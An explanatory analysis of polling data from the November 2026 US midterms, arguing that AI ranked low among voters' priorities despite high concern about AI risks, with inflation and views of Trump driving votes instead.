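After the November 2026 midterms, Cygnal found AI at the bottom of its list of issues, even though AI had about as good a chance to influence the election as any new issue gets. Warnings that AI could kill everyone were in the news that autumn. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted during a public argument about rogue AI agents, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Mousicos (2026) suggested in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that such fears could influence the midterms, citing a survey of 1,000 registered voters in which 58% opposed companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything.

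Voters still wanted tougher regulation of the AI industry, but they had voted for other reasons. Buchanan said that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents named AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

The evidence for a rising trend is also weaker than it looks, because most of it measures attitudes toward AI, not how AI ranks against other issues. Some attitudes also barely changed. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. Rasmussen found that support for regulation rose from 61% to 64% over the same months, but if the two samples were similar in size, the margin of error on that change is about ±4 points. Navigator Research has no earlier figure to compare with its 1%, because it did not offer AI as an answer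 before May.

Senior congressional staff, whose jobs depend on elections, did not expect AI to matter much either. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey, 6% of them put AI or data centers among the three issues they thought would matter most to voters, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. They could have missed a change in public opinion, but their guess was close to what later polls found.

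Trump seems to have influenced voters more than anything else in 2026. Most were exhausted and exasperated by him, according to the AP Voter Poll results in PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). In July, 81% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic had told Pew that their vote for Congress would be a vote against him. In a deep-blue state, a Republican who promised strict AI rules would have had to overcome that opposition to Trump before the promise could win many votes, while a Democrat who promised them would already have had most of those voters' support.
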